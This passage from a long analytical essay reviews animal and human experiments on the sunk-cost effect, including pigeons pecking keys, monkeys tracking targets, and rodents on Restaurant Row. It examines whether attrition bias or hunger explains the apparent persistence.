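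A bird had made 10 pecks by the decision point in both conditions, so the amount of past effort can't explain the difference. The color signaled that the odds had worsened, and without it a bird had to track its own pecks to know when to leave. The persistence therefore fails the test of equal information, and ignorance of the odds explains it better than sunk costs do.

By the same arithmetic, a bird that loses count might reasonably keep going. Suppose it has made 35 pecks without food. Escaping now takes one peck, plus an average of 21 for the next portion, or 22 in all. Five more pecks would bring it to 40, where it has an even chance of food, and it could still escape if none came. That plan takes 5 + ½ × 22 = 16 pecks on average. From the 30th peck onward, going on to 40 takes fewer pecks on average than escaping at once, though the bird would have done better to escape at 10. Persisting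 more after more pecks can therefore be a sensible response to being closer to a possible reward.

Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016), in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, object to calling the pigeons' persistence a fallacy. The governments that paid for Concorde looked irrational because they knew the project was unprofitable. If they had not known, their decision would have been merely unlucky. By that standard, the condition with color changes is the fair comparison with Concorde, and no pigeon persisted in that condition.

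Navarro and Fantino gave 68 students a similar task, with key presses and imaginary money. On average, students finished 57% of the long trials when nothing signaled the change and 35% when colored text did. Fourteen of the 39 students without signals did not use the escape key in either session, although instructions for using it were always on the screen. These 14 persisted without ever learning from experience how well escaping worked.

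### Persistence that animals learn

Pigeons can't read instructions, so their experience matters even more. Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012) tested six pigeons in *Providing a reinforcement history that reduces the sunk cost effect*, first with Navarro and Fantino's original odds and then with versions that demanded more work. The table gives the average pecks per portion of food under the two plans, including escape pecks.

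| Possible requirements | Always persist | Escape after the shortest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 40, 80 or 160 pecks | 45 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 20, 80, 160 or 320 pecks | 90 | 41 | 2.2 |
| 40, 160, 320 or 640 pecks | 180 | 81 | 2.2 |
| 10, 160, 320 or 640 pecks | 165 | 21 | 7.9 |

Five of the six birds persisted under the original odds. Four kept persisting as the requirements doubled and then doubled again, by which point persisting took 99 extra pecks per portion. Macaskill and Hackenberg then gave these four birds a final set of requirements that made escaping take about one-eighth as many pecks. Once the birds had learned to escape, they were less likely to persist in some of the conditions where they had persisted before. This suggests that pigeons respond more to the ratio between the pecks needed to persist and to escape than to the difference, which would explain why doubling every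 requirement had so little effect.

One pigeon, number 18, persisted the first time it faced the original odds. After it had learned to escape in the second version, it also escaped when it faced the original odds again. The requirements were the same both times, as were the 10 pecks it had made before it could tell that a trial was long, so experience had changed its habit of persisting.

A defender of the coherence argument could say these pigeons were still learning about their options. That defense has limits, because some of them persisted on nearly every long trial even with more than a dozen sessions in each condition. But more sessions of the same kind teach a learner little if it never tries the better option.

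Fujimaki and Sakagami asked what kind of experience might create the bias in the first place. They tested four pigeons in each of three experiments, using a cheap yellow key that needed 2 pecks and a more expensive red key. In the third experiment the red key needed at least 5 pecks, enough that each bird chose it less than 10% of the time. Three kinds of trial tested whether earlier pecking changed this preference:

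- The bird chose between red and yellow at once.
- The bird pecked a red center key 10 times, then chose.
- The bird saw an unrelated green light for about as long as 10 pecks would take, then chose.

The 10 pecks didn't reduce the number still needed on the red key, so the prospects were nominally the same in all three cases. Every bird reached the choice, so early dropouts couldn't bias the results. With no further experience of the colors, the birds nearly always chose yellow.

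Fujimaki and Sakagami then added trials on which a longer run of red pecks earned 6 seconds of access to food instead of the usual 3. Three of the four birds chose red more than 10% of the time after pecking it, but not in the other two kinds of trial. This looks like real sunk-cost sensitivity, but the effect was small. No bird reached 50%, and 10% is only four choices out of 40, because the last five sessions had eight such trials each. In the first two experiments, similar training with the usual 3 seconds of food had produced the pattern in only one of eight birds.

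The added trials also taught the birds that pecking red for a while led to a bigger meal. A bird that had just pecked red 10 times was partway through a sequence that usually ended in more food, while a bird that had watched a green light was not. The two birds therefore had the same real prospects but different expectations. The experiment shows that learning can make past effort influence a choice, but not that effort does so by itself.

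### Finishing a task already begun

Sometimes an animal stays simply because leaving takes more effort. In a 2009 experiment by Shigeru Watanabe, pigeons pecked one key part of the way to the required 30 pecks, then could either finish or switch to another key that required only 10. Three of four birds preferred to finish. But only switching required a bird to move to the other key.

Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe removed this difference in *Sunk Cost*. In their third experiment, four new pigeons pecked a green side key 10, 15 or 20 times. The key then went dark, and each bird had to peck a center key once before choosing between the green key on one side and a red key on the other. Finishing on green took the rest of the 30 pecks and red always took 10, so staying with green was never quicker. A fourth experiment repeated the procedure with another four birds.

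| Pecks already made | Pecks needed to stay | Pecks needed to switch | Stayed, third experiment | Stayed, fourth experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 71.2% | 76.5% |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 88.8% | 87.8% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 95.5% | 95.8% |

The first row matters most because the birds there did twice as much work as they needed to. Neither result in that row is statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.07 for both), but all eight birds leaned toward staying. If each bird had been equally likely to lean either way, all eight would lean the same way about once in 128 times. The preference is probably real, and having to move between keys doesn't explain it.

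The bias was smaller in Pattison and colleagues' first experiment, where eight birds made their initial pecks on the center key and then had to move to a side key whether they stayed with the original color or switched. When both options required 15 pecks, they stayed 71% of the time. When staying required 20 and switching 15, they stayed 44% of the time. The birds may have had trouble telling 15 pecks from 20, but the 71% shows that they preferred the original color even when the work was equal.

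The birds in the table persisted more after making more pecks, but each peck also left them one fewer to finish. Their prospects were therefore not equal, so the increase doesn't show that past investment caused the persistence. Magalhães and White made this criticism in 2014.

Results from another group of four birds in the fourth experiment raise a more serious doubt. These birds also made 0, 10, 15 or 20 initial pecks on the green key, but the number it then required varied randomly among 10, 15, 20 and 30. The average was just under 19, close to the 20 further pecks that the other birds chose to make after 10 initial pecks. All four birds strongly preferred the red key, which required 10 pecks, regardless of how many initial pecks they had made.

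Pattison and colleagues used this group to rule out a simple preference for variable requirements, and the results do rule it out. The results also suggest that the initial pecks mattered because of what they predicted. If spending 10 pecks on green had made green more attractive in itself, these birds should have gone back to it too. The birds that did go back had learned that, after some pecks at green, food came fairly soon. Choosing green over 10 pecks at red was still a mistake, but they may have misjudged how much work remained.

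Magalhães and White varied the initial investment more widely in their 2014 experiment, from 1 peck to 35, and the larger investment produced more persistence. Fujimaki and Sakagami suggest that this wide gap may explain why the effect was stronger than in their own work. The 2014 experiment is better evidence than anything in the table that the amount invested matters.

In *The sunk cost effect in pigeons and people*, White and Magalhães (2015) argued that a known preference for rewards that follow more work could explain the effect. On that account, a bird that has pecked 35 times values the food more than a bird that has pecked once, so their internal states differ. Past effort would indeed change the choice, but by changing how much the bird values the food still to come. The evidence would then fail the third test, which requires equal internal states.

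### Monkeys following a moving target

The experiment by Watzek and Brosnan required continuous effort instead of separate pecks. Each monkey used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving circle. It earned a banana-flavored pellet after 1 second on half the trials, after 5 seconds on a quarter and after 7 seconds on the rest. If the cursor left the circle, the trial ended without a pellet and a new one began.

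A monkey that always persists tracks for an average of 3.5 seconds per pellet. One that quits after an unrewarded second succeeds half the time, so it averages 2 seconds per pellet, plus the time to catch each new circle. Persisting therefore wastes time early in a long trial, but after 5 seconds without a pellet, exactly 2 seconds remain, so starting again would save no time.

Watzek and Brosnan began with 26 capuchins and 7 rhesus macaques, and 13 capuchins and 6 macaques passed the training. The monkeys earned a pellet on nearly all 1-second trials. Capuchins' odds of finishing were about 11 times lower on 5-second trials and 19 times lower on 7-second trials than on 1-second trials, while macaques' odds were only about 4 and 5.5 times lower. So the monkeys quit some long trials, but less often than they should have.

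In one condition, the background darkened after 1 second and again after 5 to signal how the monkeys' chances had changed. With this signal, the capuchins' odds of finishing a long trial fell by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9, and the macaques' by 1.3 to 1.5. Not knowing their chances therefore explains part of the monkeys' persistence, especially in capuchins. But unlike Navarro and Fantino's pigeons, the monkeys often kept going even with the signal.

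Some of the remaining persistence may be learned. To enter the test, a monkey had to earn a pellet on at least 80% of trials in two blocks while the required time rose to as much as 8 seconds. Training therefore rewarded persistence and excluded the least persistent animals. During the test, the monkeys gradually quit more long trials, and they did so faster with the signal. Watzek and Brosnan doubt that learning is the main explanation, for two reasons. The amount of training a monkey needed didn't predict how often it finished, and the monkeys' performance leveled off while they were still completing at least a quarter of the long trials.

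Watzek and Brosnan's most direct evidence for sunk-cost sensitivity comes from comparing trials of different lengths with the same time left. With 2 seconds left, for example, a monkey has already tracked for 3 seconds in a 5-second trial but for 5 seconds in a 7-second trial. Each extra second remaining multiplied the odds of finishing by about 0.62 in 5-second trials and 0.69 in 7-second trials. Watzek and Brosnan conclude that, with the same time left, monkeys were more likely to finish if they had already tracked for longer.

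The two monkeys in this comparison don't have the same information, however. After 3 seconds, a monkey can't tell whether the trial will last 5 seconds or 7, so it can expect to wait another 3 on average. After 5 seconds, it can know that exactly 2 remain. When 4 seconds are actually left, a monkey that has tracked for 1 second can expect to wait 5 more, while one that has tracked for 3 seconds can expect to wait 3 more. At every point of comparison, the monkey that has spent more also has better prospects, as far as it can tell. The background colors don't remove this difference, because they don't distinguish a 5-second trial from a 7-second trial before the fifth second.

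The comparison may also suffer from attrition bias. Losing the target counts as quitting, even if the monkey's hand slipped. The monkey is more likely to have been attentive and steady in trials that reach 5 seconds, so those trials would be more likely to succeed even if the time already spent had no effect on its persistence. Watzek and Brosnan's statistics account for differences in persistence between monkeys, but not for changes in the same monkey's attention from trial to trial.

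### Mice pressing levers

Schneider, Ballintyn and colleagues (2021), in *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, tested 10 thirsty mice in 160 sessions. One lever always gave a small drop of water for a fixed number of presses, either 6 or 12. The other gave a drop two or five times as large, but required more presses after each success. Mice usually began with the large drop and switched to the small one as the number of presses for the large one rose. Later they sometimes went back and kept pressing for a large drop that was no longer worth the effort.

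Schneider and colleagues sorted these attempts by the number of presses already made and the number still needed. With the same number left, mice that had pressed more were more likely to finish in three of the four combinations of required presses and reward size (F = 31.8, 8.4 and 6.76). In the fourth, where the large drop was only twice the size of the small one and the small one took 6 presses, the effect wasn't statistically significant (F = 3.1, p = 0.08).

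They describe the mice as close to rational in that fourth setting. They also cite this result as evidence that the mice weren't simply responding to the nearness of the reward, because nearness should have affected all four settings. Neither conclusion is secure, because a p-value of 0.08 doesn't show that an effect is absent, and the mice chose the large drop least often in this setting, which left fewer attempts to analyze.

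A mouse that changed levers in the middle of an attempt heard a burst of white noise as punishment. The noise gave mice a reason to stay, but it doesn't explain why those that had pressed more would be more likely to stay. A light that brightened with each press until the water was ready might explain this. A mouse that had made 45 of 50 presses may have seen a brighter light than one that had made 5 of 10, although both had 5 left.

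Matching the number of presses left makes the prospects roughly equal, but attrition bias is a serious problem. Suppose mice that badly want water start 100 attempts, and mice that hardly care start another 100. The keen mice abandon 10% of their remaining attempts during every 10 presses, and the indifferent mice abandon half of theirs. At the start, 70% of all attempts will last through the next 10 presses. After 20 presses, 81 keen and 25 indifferent attempts are left, and about 81% of those will last through the next 10. Persistence has risen by 11 percentage points because most of the indifferent attempts have ended, not because any mouse has become more reluctant to quit.

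Schneider and colleagues let the mice decide how much to invest, so the attempts with the largest sunk costs were also the ones the mice had been most willing to continue. Comparing each mouse only with itself wouldn't remove this bias, because the same mouse can be keen on one attempt and indifferent on another. Pattison and colleagues avoided the bias by requiring every pigeon to make the initial pecks before it could choose.

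## Whether rodents' reluctance to stop waiting is a sunk-cost effect

Like the mice that Schneider and colleagues tested, the animals in the best-known experiment on the subject chose how much to invest. In that experiment, Brian Sweis, David Redish and colleagues at the University of Minnesota (2018) reported that animals grew more reluctant to quit the longer they had waited, like the waiting mouse described earlier. Ott, Masset and colleagues argued in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (2022) that an animal that ignores sunk costs would produce the same pattern. Redish, Abram and colleagues rejected that explanation in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (2022).

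### Restaurant Row and Web-Surf

In the rodent task, called Restaurant Row, a hungry animal runs around a maze with four feeding stations, or restaurants. Each restaurant serves one flavor of pellet. Smithsonian Magazine lists the flavors as banana, chocolate, grape and plain. A visit goes like this:

1. The animal enters the restaurant's offer zone and hears a tone. The pitch signals how long it would have to wait for the pellet, a random delay of 1 to 30 seconds. The countdown doesn't start yet.
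2. The animal either skips the offer and runs on to the next restaurant, or accepts it by stepping into the wait zone.
3. In the wait zone the countdown runs, and the pitch falls as the pellet gets closer.
4. The animal either waits until the end and eats, or quits. If it quits, it loses the offer and has to move on.

The rodents had one hour to gather food, according to *Sticking with the wrong choice* (2018), a press release from the university's medical school. Time spent at one restaurant, in either zone, therefore left less time for the others.

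The human version, Web-Surf, replaces the pellets with short videos and the restaurants with four galleries, each on a subject such as kittens or bike accidents. A download bar shows the delay and begins to shrink only after the person accepts the offer. The session lasts 30 minutes. Sweis and colleagues tested 32 mice, 10 rats and 65 undergraduates.

Subjects in these tasks usually accept delays below some threshold and skip longer ones. The threshold depends on the individual and the flavor. A mouse might accept banana for up to about 18 seconds, but plain for only 12. People's thresholds roughly match how they rate and rank the videos. So the subjects weigh the wait against how much they want the reward.

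At the same restaurant, a mouse has 10 seconds left whether it has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second offer or 15 seconds of a 25-second one. Sweis and colleagues made this comparison for many combinations of time spent and time left. In all three species, subjects that had waited longer were more likely to finish, and the difference was greater when more of the countdown remained. This comparison is better than the ones with pigeons and monkeys because the mouse can hear from the tone how long it still has to wait, so it doesn't need to infer this from how long it has already waited.

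Subjects that spent longer in the offer zone before accepting an offer were no more likely to finish the wait. Sweis and colleagues used this result to argue against explanations based on hunger. An animal uses about as much energy in one zone as in the other, so if growing hunger made the pellet more valuable, time in either zone should make the animal more persistent. They suggested that sunk costs begin to matter only once the animal has committed to waiting.

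This argument has some force, but an effect in the offer zone would be hard to detect. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* reports a median time of only 1.7 seconds in the offer phase of an online version of Web-Surf. People also took longest to decide on offers close to their thresholds. If subjects are more likely to abandon such offers later, this would tend to hide any extra persistence caused by the time they spent deciding.

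### How dropouts could produce the pattern

Ott and colleagues begin by asking why the animals quit. The pellet is guaranteed, and the mouse knows the delay before it accepts. If the pellet was worth a 25-second wait, it must still be worth waiting for when only 15 seconds remain. A mouse that quits presumably values the wait differently than when it accepted, even though the offer hasn't changed.

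Their model represents that valuation with a single number, the willingness to wait, measured in seconds. Let O be the offered delay, h the animal's usual threshold, and t the time it has waited:

- Willingness at the start: W₀ = h + choice noise
- Accept the offer if W₀ > O
- Willingness one second later: Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + drift noise
- Quit if Wₜ < O − t

Both kinds of noise are random numbers that average zero. O − t is the time left, so the simulated animal stays as long as it is willing to wait that long. Its rule for quitting uses the time already spent only to work out how much remains.

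The pattern can still arise. Suppose a mouse's threshold is 18 seconds, but its willingness to wait on any visit is equally likely to be 10, 14, 18, 22 or 26 seconds. This willingness stays constant until exactly 10 seconds are left, when a startling noise lowers it by 9 seconds.

| Willingness at the start | 15-second offer (5 seconds spent, 10 left) | 25-second offer (15 seconds spent, 10 left) |
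|---|---|---|
| 10 | Skips | Skips |
| 14 | Skips | Skips |
| 18 | Accepts, falls to 9, quits | Skips |
| 22 | Accepts, falls to 13, stays | Skips |
| 26 | Accepts, falls to 17, stays | Accepts, falls to 17, stays |

After 5 seconds of waiting, the mouse stays on two visits out of three, and after 15 seconds it always stays. This difference is attrition bias within a single mouse, because the mouse accepts the longer wait only when it is unusually keen, and it is still keen when 10 seconds remain. An observer who can't see the first column would wrongly conclude that the longer wait had made the mouse more persistent.

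Random drift in the mouse's willingness to wait adds to the bias. Suppose the mouse accepts two 25-second offers, each time when it is willing to wait 26 seconds. On one visit, its willingness falls to 23 seconds in the first second, and it quits because 24 seconds remain. On the other, its willingness rises to 29 seconds, and it stays. The mouse therefore keeps waiting on the visits when its willingness rose or didn't fall far.

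Ott and colleagues simulated a million offers, spread evenly between 0 and 30 seconds. They set h to 18 seconds, the standard deviation of the choice noise to 5 seconds, and that of the drift noise to 3 seconds. The simulated animal accepted about 73% of 15-second offers, and its willingness when it accepted them averaged about 20 seconds. It accepted only about 8% of 25-second offers, with an average willingness of about 27 seconds when it did. The simulation reproduced the main result of 2018, that with the same time left, the animal was more likely to finish if it had already waited longer.

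The model's assumption that willingness varies is reasonable, because animals sometimes accept and sometimes reject the same delay for the same flavor. *How over interpretation of simple behavioral models can lead to unexpected results* (Powell, Gupta and colleagues) found that rats' flavor preferences in a modified version of Restaurant Row were fairly stable but changed from day to day, more in some rats than in others.

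Ott and colleagues call their simulated animal rational, but that is too generous if its willingness to wait drifts for no good reason. Such an animal will sometimes accept a wait, lose several seconds and leave with nothing. This inconsistency wastes time, but it is not attachment to a sunk cost. If the changes instead reflect hunger or new information, they may not be a flaw.

### Whether dropouts explain the data

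Redish and colleagues agree that the model produces the pattern, but they deny that attrition bias is the reason and that the model describes real animals well.

They found that time already spent increased persistence mainly in bad deals, where the value of the wait was negative. They define this value as the animal's threshold minus the time left. For a mouse with an 18-second threshold, a 25-second offer starts at −7 and reaches zero after 7 seconds. The difference between bad and good deals was statistically significant in two sets of mice (p < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in both), one set of rats (p = 10⁻⁶²) and two sets of people tested online (p = 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁴), but not in the undergraduates from 2018 (p = 0.27).

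The larger effect in bad deals matters for coherence because a mouse in a bad deal seems to contradict its own choices. With 22 seconds left, it keeps waiting for a pellet that it would usually refuse if the restaurant newly offered it with a 22-second wait. Redish and colleagues think the mouse accepted the offer by mistake and is reluctant to leave because correcting the mistake would waste time. But a mouse that accepted a 25-second wait because it was unusually keen that day would probably accept a new offer of 22 seconds as well. And when Redish and colleagues simulated mice whose willingness to wait varies, they also found a larger effect in bad deals. The finding therefore can't distinguish a mouse that cares about sunk costs from one whose willingness varies.

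Their next argument comes from a simulation in which the animal accepts every offer, however reluctant it is. This should remove the selection caused by animals choosing which offers to accept. The attrition bias shrank by Redish and colleagues' measure, but the apparent sunk-cost effect was at least as strong as before.

They then tried 36 combinations of choice noise and drift noise. Attrition bias depended on the choice noise (F = 92, p = 10⁻¹¹) but not detectably on the drift noise (F = 0.2, p = 0.65). The apparent sunk-cost effect rose with the drift noise (F = 56, p = 10⁻⁸) and had no linear relation to the choice noise (F = 0.01, p = 0.9), although it was largest at intermediate levels of choice noise. The bias and the effect were not linearly related either (p = 0.32). Redish and colleagues conclude that attrition bias is neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

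That conclusion depends on a narrow measure of attrition bias, which counts only differences in willingness at the start of the wait. Ott and colleagues also count the loss of visits on which willingness drifted downward. They had already noted that the pattern appears even when every wait starts with the same willingness, because drift alone can produce it. On their account, one would expect the effect to increase with the drift noise.

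Accepting every offer doesn't fully remove selection at the start, either, because the simulated animal still quits when its willingness is below the time left. In the example with five levels of willingness, a mouse that had to accept every 25-second offer would leave almost immediately on four visits out of five. As before, only the visit with a willingness of 26 would reach the point where 10 seconds remain.

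Redish and colleagues also changed the rule for quitting. In the original model, the animal's quitting point falls by one second every second, and its willingness can drift upward without limit. Both features make the animal less likely to quit as time passes. The effect shrank when they fixed the quitting point at the full length of the offer, and disappeared when they also capped willingness.

But the falling quitting point is just the time left, which is 10 seconds for both mice in the comparison. An animal whose quitting point stayed at 25 seconds would give up with one second left if its willingness had fallen to 24. Such an animal ignores how close the pellet is as well as the past. The ceiling prevents the upward drift that makes the surviving waits unrepresentative, so the disappearance of the effect is consistent with attrition bias.

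Their strongest evidence against the model comes from individual animals. They estimated each animal's choice noise from how sharply it switched from accepting to skipping as delays grew, then compared the animal with simulations that had similar choice noise. They compared the size of the apparent sunk-cost effect and the baseline slope, which is how steeply the chance of finishing falls with longer delays when the animal has just begun to wait. A small p-value in the table means that the model and the animals differed reliably.

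| Animals | Size of the effect | Baseline slope |
|---|---|---|
| Mice early in training | p = 0.12 | p = 10⁻³⁵ |
| Mice late in training | p = 0.17 | p = 10⁻³⁵ |
| 21 rats with no offer zone | p = 0.5 | p = 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 rats with both zones | p = 0.04 | p = 0.002 |
| 15 more rats with both zones | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |

The model's baseline slope was wrong in every group. Its effect size had no detectable error in three of the five groups, but Redish and colleagues point out that this was only with the wrong slopes. The model therefore describes these animals' decisions poorly. Part of the mismatch may come from giving every simulated animal a threshold of 18 seconds, when real thresholds vary.

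Ott and colleagues offered the model as proof that the pattern can appear without any sensitivity to sunk costs, not as a full explanation of the animals' behavior. A poor fit doesn't undo that proof, but it does leave open whether attrition bias accounts for all of the effect in real mice or only part of it.

### Two definitions of sunk-cost sensitivity

Much of the disagreement is about what "sunk-cost effect" means. Redish and colleagues define sensitivity to sunk costs as commitment that grows with the time spent. Ott and colleagues' simulated animal becomes less likely to quit as it waits, so Redish and colleagues say that it meets the "literal definition" and that the model has the effect built in.

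Ott and colleagues mean that the time spent must itself influence the decision. In their model it doesn't, once the animal's willingness is known:

P(stay | willingness, time left, time spent) = P(stay | willingness, time left)

An experimenter can't observe willingness directly, though, and without it the time spent does help predict the choice:

P(stay | time left, time spent) ≠ P(stay | time left)

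Both statements are true of the same simulated animal. Suppose its willingness is 20 seconds and it has 10 seconds left. Whether it had already waited 5 seconds or 15 would make no difference to whether it stays, as long as its willingness remained 20 seconds. The animal considers only the future, but observers can't see the valuation it uses to decide.

The definition that Ott and colleagues use is the relevant one for the coherence argument. An animal that stays because of the time it has already lost might give us reason to doubt that selection produces forward-looking agents, but one that stays because it wants the food does not. Under the broader definition, even a forager that ignored its past would count as sensitive to sunk costs if its appetite varied between visits and it quit sooner when it was less hungry.

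So the 2018 comparison does not establish sunk-cost sensitivity, because it doesn't rule out a statistical artifact or hold the animal's internal state constant. Ott and colleagues make the same criticism of the experiment with capuchins and macaques. But they haven't shown that the mice ignore sunk costs. A mouse's willingness to wait, which isn't observed directly, could increase because the mouse has already been waiting, and the data would look much the same.

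### Attention and predictability

If the effect is real, it should depend on whether the subject notices the time passing. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* reports a test of this with people recruited online. In the ordinary version of Web-Surf, 259 people waited for their videos. Another 280 also had to watch a button while they waited and click it whenever it darkened, which was every 7 to 10 seconds.

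In the ordinary version, the effect of the time left depended on the time already spent, which is the usual pattern (F = 26.7, p < 0.001). The version with the button showed no sign of this pattern (F = 0.15, p = 0.70), and the difference between the versions was significant (F = 12.62, p < 0.001). The researchers suggest that people have to attend to a cost before it can influence them.

With the button, people also accepted slightly fewer offers, 69.6% instead of 73.4%, and quit only 1.3% of the waits they began, compared with 3.1% in the ordinary version. With so few quits, past waiting could do little to raise the chance of finishing, and attrition bias would also be harder to detect. Ott and colleagues add that the button may have given people a different goal, so that they were no longer just weighing the video against the wait.

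Predictable delays also weaken the effect. Redish and colleagues describe two rat tasks that had no separate offer zone. In one, each feeding site had a fixed delay for the day, so a rat knew all four delays after one lap. In the other, the delay was random on every visit. The effect was smaller when the rats knew the delays, but it was still present.

Attrition bias could explain this result even if uncertainty doesn't make rats care more about the past. The rats with known delays were also more consistent about which delays they accepted. In Ott and colleagues' model, this means their willingness to wait varied less, which would leave less room for attrition bias. The result would be stronger evidence against this explanation if the effect had stayed the same size while the rats' choices became more consistent.

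An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2012), offered sunk costs as an explanation for how rats chose among three feeders, even though each feeder's delay stayed the same throughout a session.

The timing of the effect also has two possible explanations. In the task with random delays, the effect began only after about 5 seconds of waiting, while in the task with known delays it began at once. Redish and colleagues infer that the rats spent the first few seconds deciding whether to stay, and that sunk costs began to count only after they had decided. This fits the lack of an effect in the offer zone. But in tasks without an offer zone, animals seldom quit during the first few seconds. If few waits end in that time, those that continue are still nearly a fair sample, so there is little attrition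 bias at first.

### Changing the offer during the wait

Ott and colleagues propose an experiment that could tell the two explanations apart. While a mouse is waiting, the experimenter replaces the countdown with a new one, choosing both the time of the change and the new delay at random, independently of the original offer. A mouse that has waited 5 seconds and a mouse that has waited 15 might then both hear the tone that signals 10 more seconds. The experimenter compares how often mice stay in each case.

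In the original task, a mouse that has waited 15 seconds and has 10 left must have accepted a 25-second offer. In the new task, it might have accepted a 17-second or 30-second offer, so the times waited and remaining are weaker evidence of how keen it was at the start. Ott and colleagues also assume that the mouse evaluates the new delay with a fresh willingness to wait.

They simulated two kinds of animal in this task. One ignored sunk costs, and the time it had already spent no longer predicted whether it would stay. The other became willing to wait an extra second for every second it had waited, and it was still more likely to stay the longer it had waited. The experiment can therefore distinguish the two kinds of animal if the assumption of a fresh evaluation holds.

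That assumption is doubtful for a real mouse. If it accepted a long wait because it was very hungry, it will still be hungry when the tone changes, and less hungry mice will already have left. Greater persistence after longer waits would then be hard to interpret. Finding no difference would be more informative, because it would suggest that neither sunk costs nor dropouts had much influence. Ott and colleagues also suggest offering the animal a small reward for giving up at random moments, which would show how much it values continuing to wait.

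*Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) used a related design with 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online. Participants chose whether to solve a mental arithmetic problem to advance an imaginary project that had a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of earning them a dollar. Some projects ended after one problem. Others required a second, and participants saw a new difficulty level and new odds before deciding whether to continue.

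Given the same difficulty and odds, people were substantially more willing to take on a problem if they had already solved one for that project than if the project was new. They were also more likely to continue to a hard problem if the previous one had been hard rather than easy. In Restaurant Row, the first offer determines what remains to be done, but here it didn't, because the next problem had new difficulty and odds.

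Dropouts could still have contributed to the result. Only people who had accepted the first problem decided whether to do the second, so those decisions came disproportionately from moments when people felt like doing arithmetic, while decisions about new projects came from all moments. The main analysis also left out cases where people got the first problem wrong, which might have removed some of their less attentive moments. Bogdanov and colleagues adjusted statistically for lasting differences between people, but a person's mood can change from one project to the next.

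Experimenters could remove this kind of selection from Restaurant Row by shutting each mouse in the wait zone for either 5 or 15 seconds, chosen at random, then opening the door and sounding the tone for 10 more seconds. No mouse could drop out before making its choice, so the two groups would be equally keen on average when the door closed. If the mice held for 15 seconds were more likely to stay, the extra waiting would be the cause, although it might have worked by making them hungrier.

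## Experiments that change the animal's hunger or effort

Researchers at Oxford have tested the influence of hunger by controlling how hungry their animals, mostly starlings, are. Their decoy experiment suggests that hunger can make a consistent bird look inconsistent. They also found that birds prefer food they first encountered when hungry, even after they have eaten, which is much harder to reconcile with coherent preferences than the decoy result.

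### Hunger and the decoy

In Schuck-Paim and colleagues' experiment, starlings seemed to change their preference between two good food sources depending on which poor "decoy" was offered with them. Each source was a colored key. A bird pecked the key, waited, pecked again to get food, and then waited another 60 seconds for the next trial. This 60-second wait made the two decoys very different.

| Source | Units of food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, including the 60-second gap |
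|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large portion | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Short delay | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Rich decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Lean decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Food per second of delay predicts starlings' preferences well, and the two decoys are equally poor by that measure. But over a whole session the rich decoy supplies four times as much food as the lean one, so birds with the lean decoy were hungrier when they chose.

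One psychological explanation of decoy effects is that an option looks better beside something it clearly beats. The large portion gives the same amount of food as the rich decoy, but sooner, so the rich decoy should make the large portion more attractive. If hungrier birds care more about getting a big meal, the lean decoy should have that effect instead.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested three groups of birds. Every bird experienced a high-intake treatment, with the rich decoy or equivalent extra food, and a low-intake treatment, with the lean decoy or its equivalent. Each treatment lasted 20 sessions, and the researchers analyzed the last five.

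| Group | Birds | Did low intake strengthen the preference for the large portion? |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, but extra food to match what each decoy would have supplied | 10 | Yes (F = 12.1, p < 0.008) |
| Decoys, with intake left to differ | 6 | Probably (F = 7.4, p = 0.06) |
| Decoys, with extra food to equalize intake | 6 | No difference detected (F = 0.2, p = 0.68) |

The shift went in the direction expected if hunger caused it. When intake differed between the decoy treatments, the preference for the large portion also rose more steeply over a session with the lean decoy than with the rich one (F = 27.35, p = 0.006), which makes sense if the difference in hunger was growing. Among the birds with equalized intake, the researchers detected no difference in how steeply the preference rose (p = 0.32).

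A consistent chooser shouldn't pick an option more often just because a third option is added. When the birds with unequal intake were compared within a single treatment, where their hunger was the same, adding the decoy to the choice made no detectable difference (p > 0.1), though tests on so few birds could have missed a small effect. These birds did choose the short delay more often from all three sources in the rich-decoy treatment than from the two good sources in the lean-decoy treatment (F = 7.8, p = 0.049), but they were also hungrier in one treatment than in the other, which could explain the difference.

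Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger matters because each extra bit of food benefits a bird less as its reserves grow. Suppose the benefit of reserves is their square root. Getting five units of food instead of two is then worth √6 − √3 = 0.72 to a bird with reserves of 1, but only √14 − √11 = 0.43 to a bird with reserves of 9. Choosing the smaller meal is therefore a worse mistake for the hungrier bird.

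Choosing the poorer source is still a mistake for both birds, because the large portion also gives more food per minute. A bird that strictly maximized its benefit would choose the large portion every time, hungry or not. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that starlings keep sampling the poorer source in case it has improved, and do so less when they have more to lose by it. They also suggest that well-fed birds may be less attentive, since birds took longer to start pecking when their intake was higher. Hunger can explain why the birds chose the poorer source more often in one treatment than in the other, but not why they chose it at all.

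The same explanation might apply to other reported inconsistencies. In an earlier experiment, gray jays made 25 choices, either between one raisin and three or between two single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 meters inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 meters inside, where the danger presumably seemed greater. The jays that had seen only single raisins were more willing to go deeper. Their seemingly irrelevant earlier choices may have mattered because they had collected only about 25 raisins each, compared with about 62 in the other group, and so had more to gain from the three raisins.

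Hummingbirds, too, changed their preference between two flower types when experimenters added a poorer third type. The good flowers yielded 81.9 and 92.0 joules per second and the poor one 59.5, so birds that made about a fifth of their visits to the poor flower would probably have gained energy more slowly. Hunger is a plausible explanation in both cases, but testing it would require repeating the experiments with the birds' food supply held equal.

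### Food met while hungry

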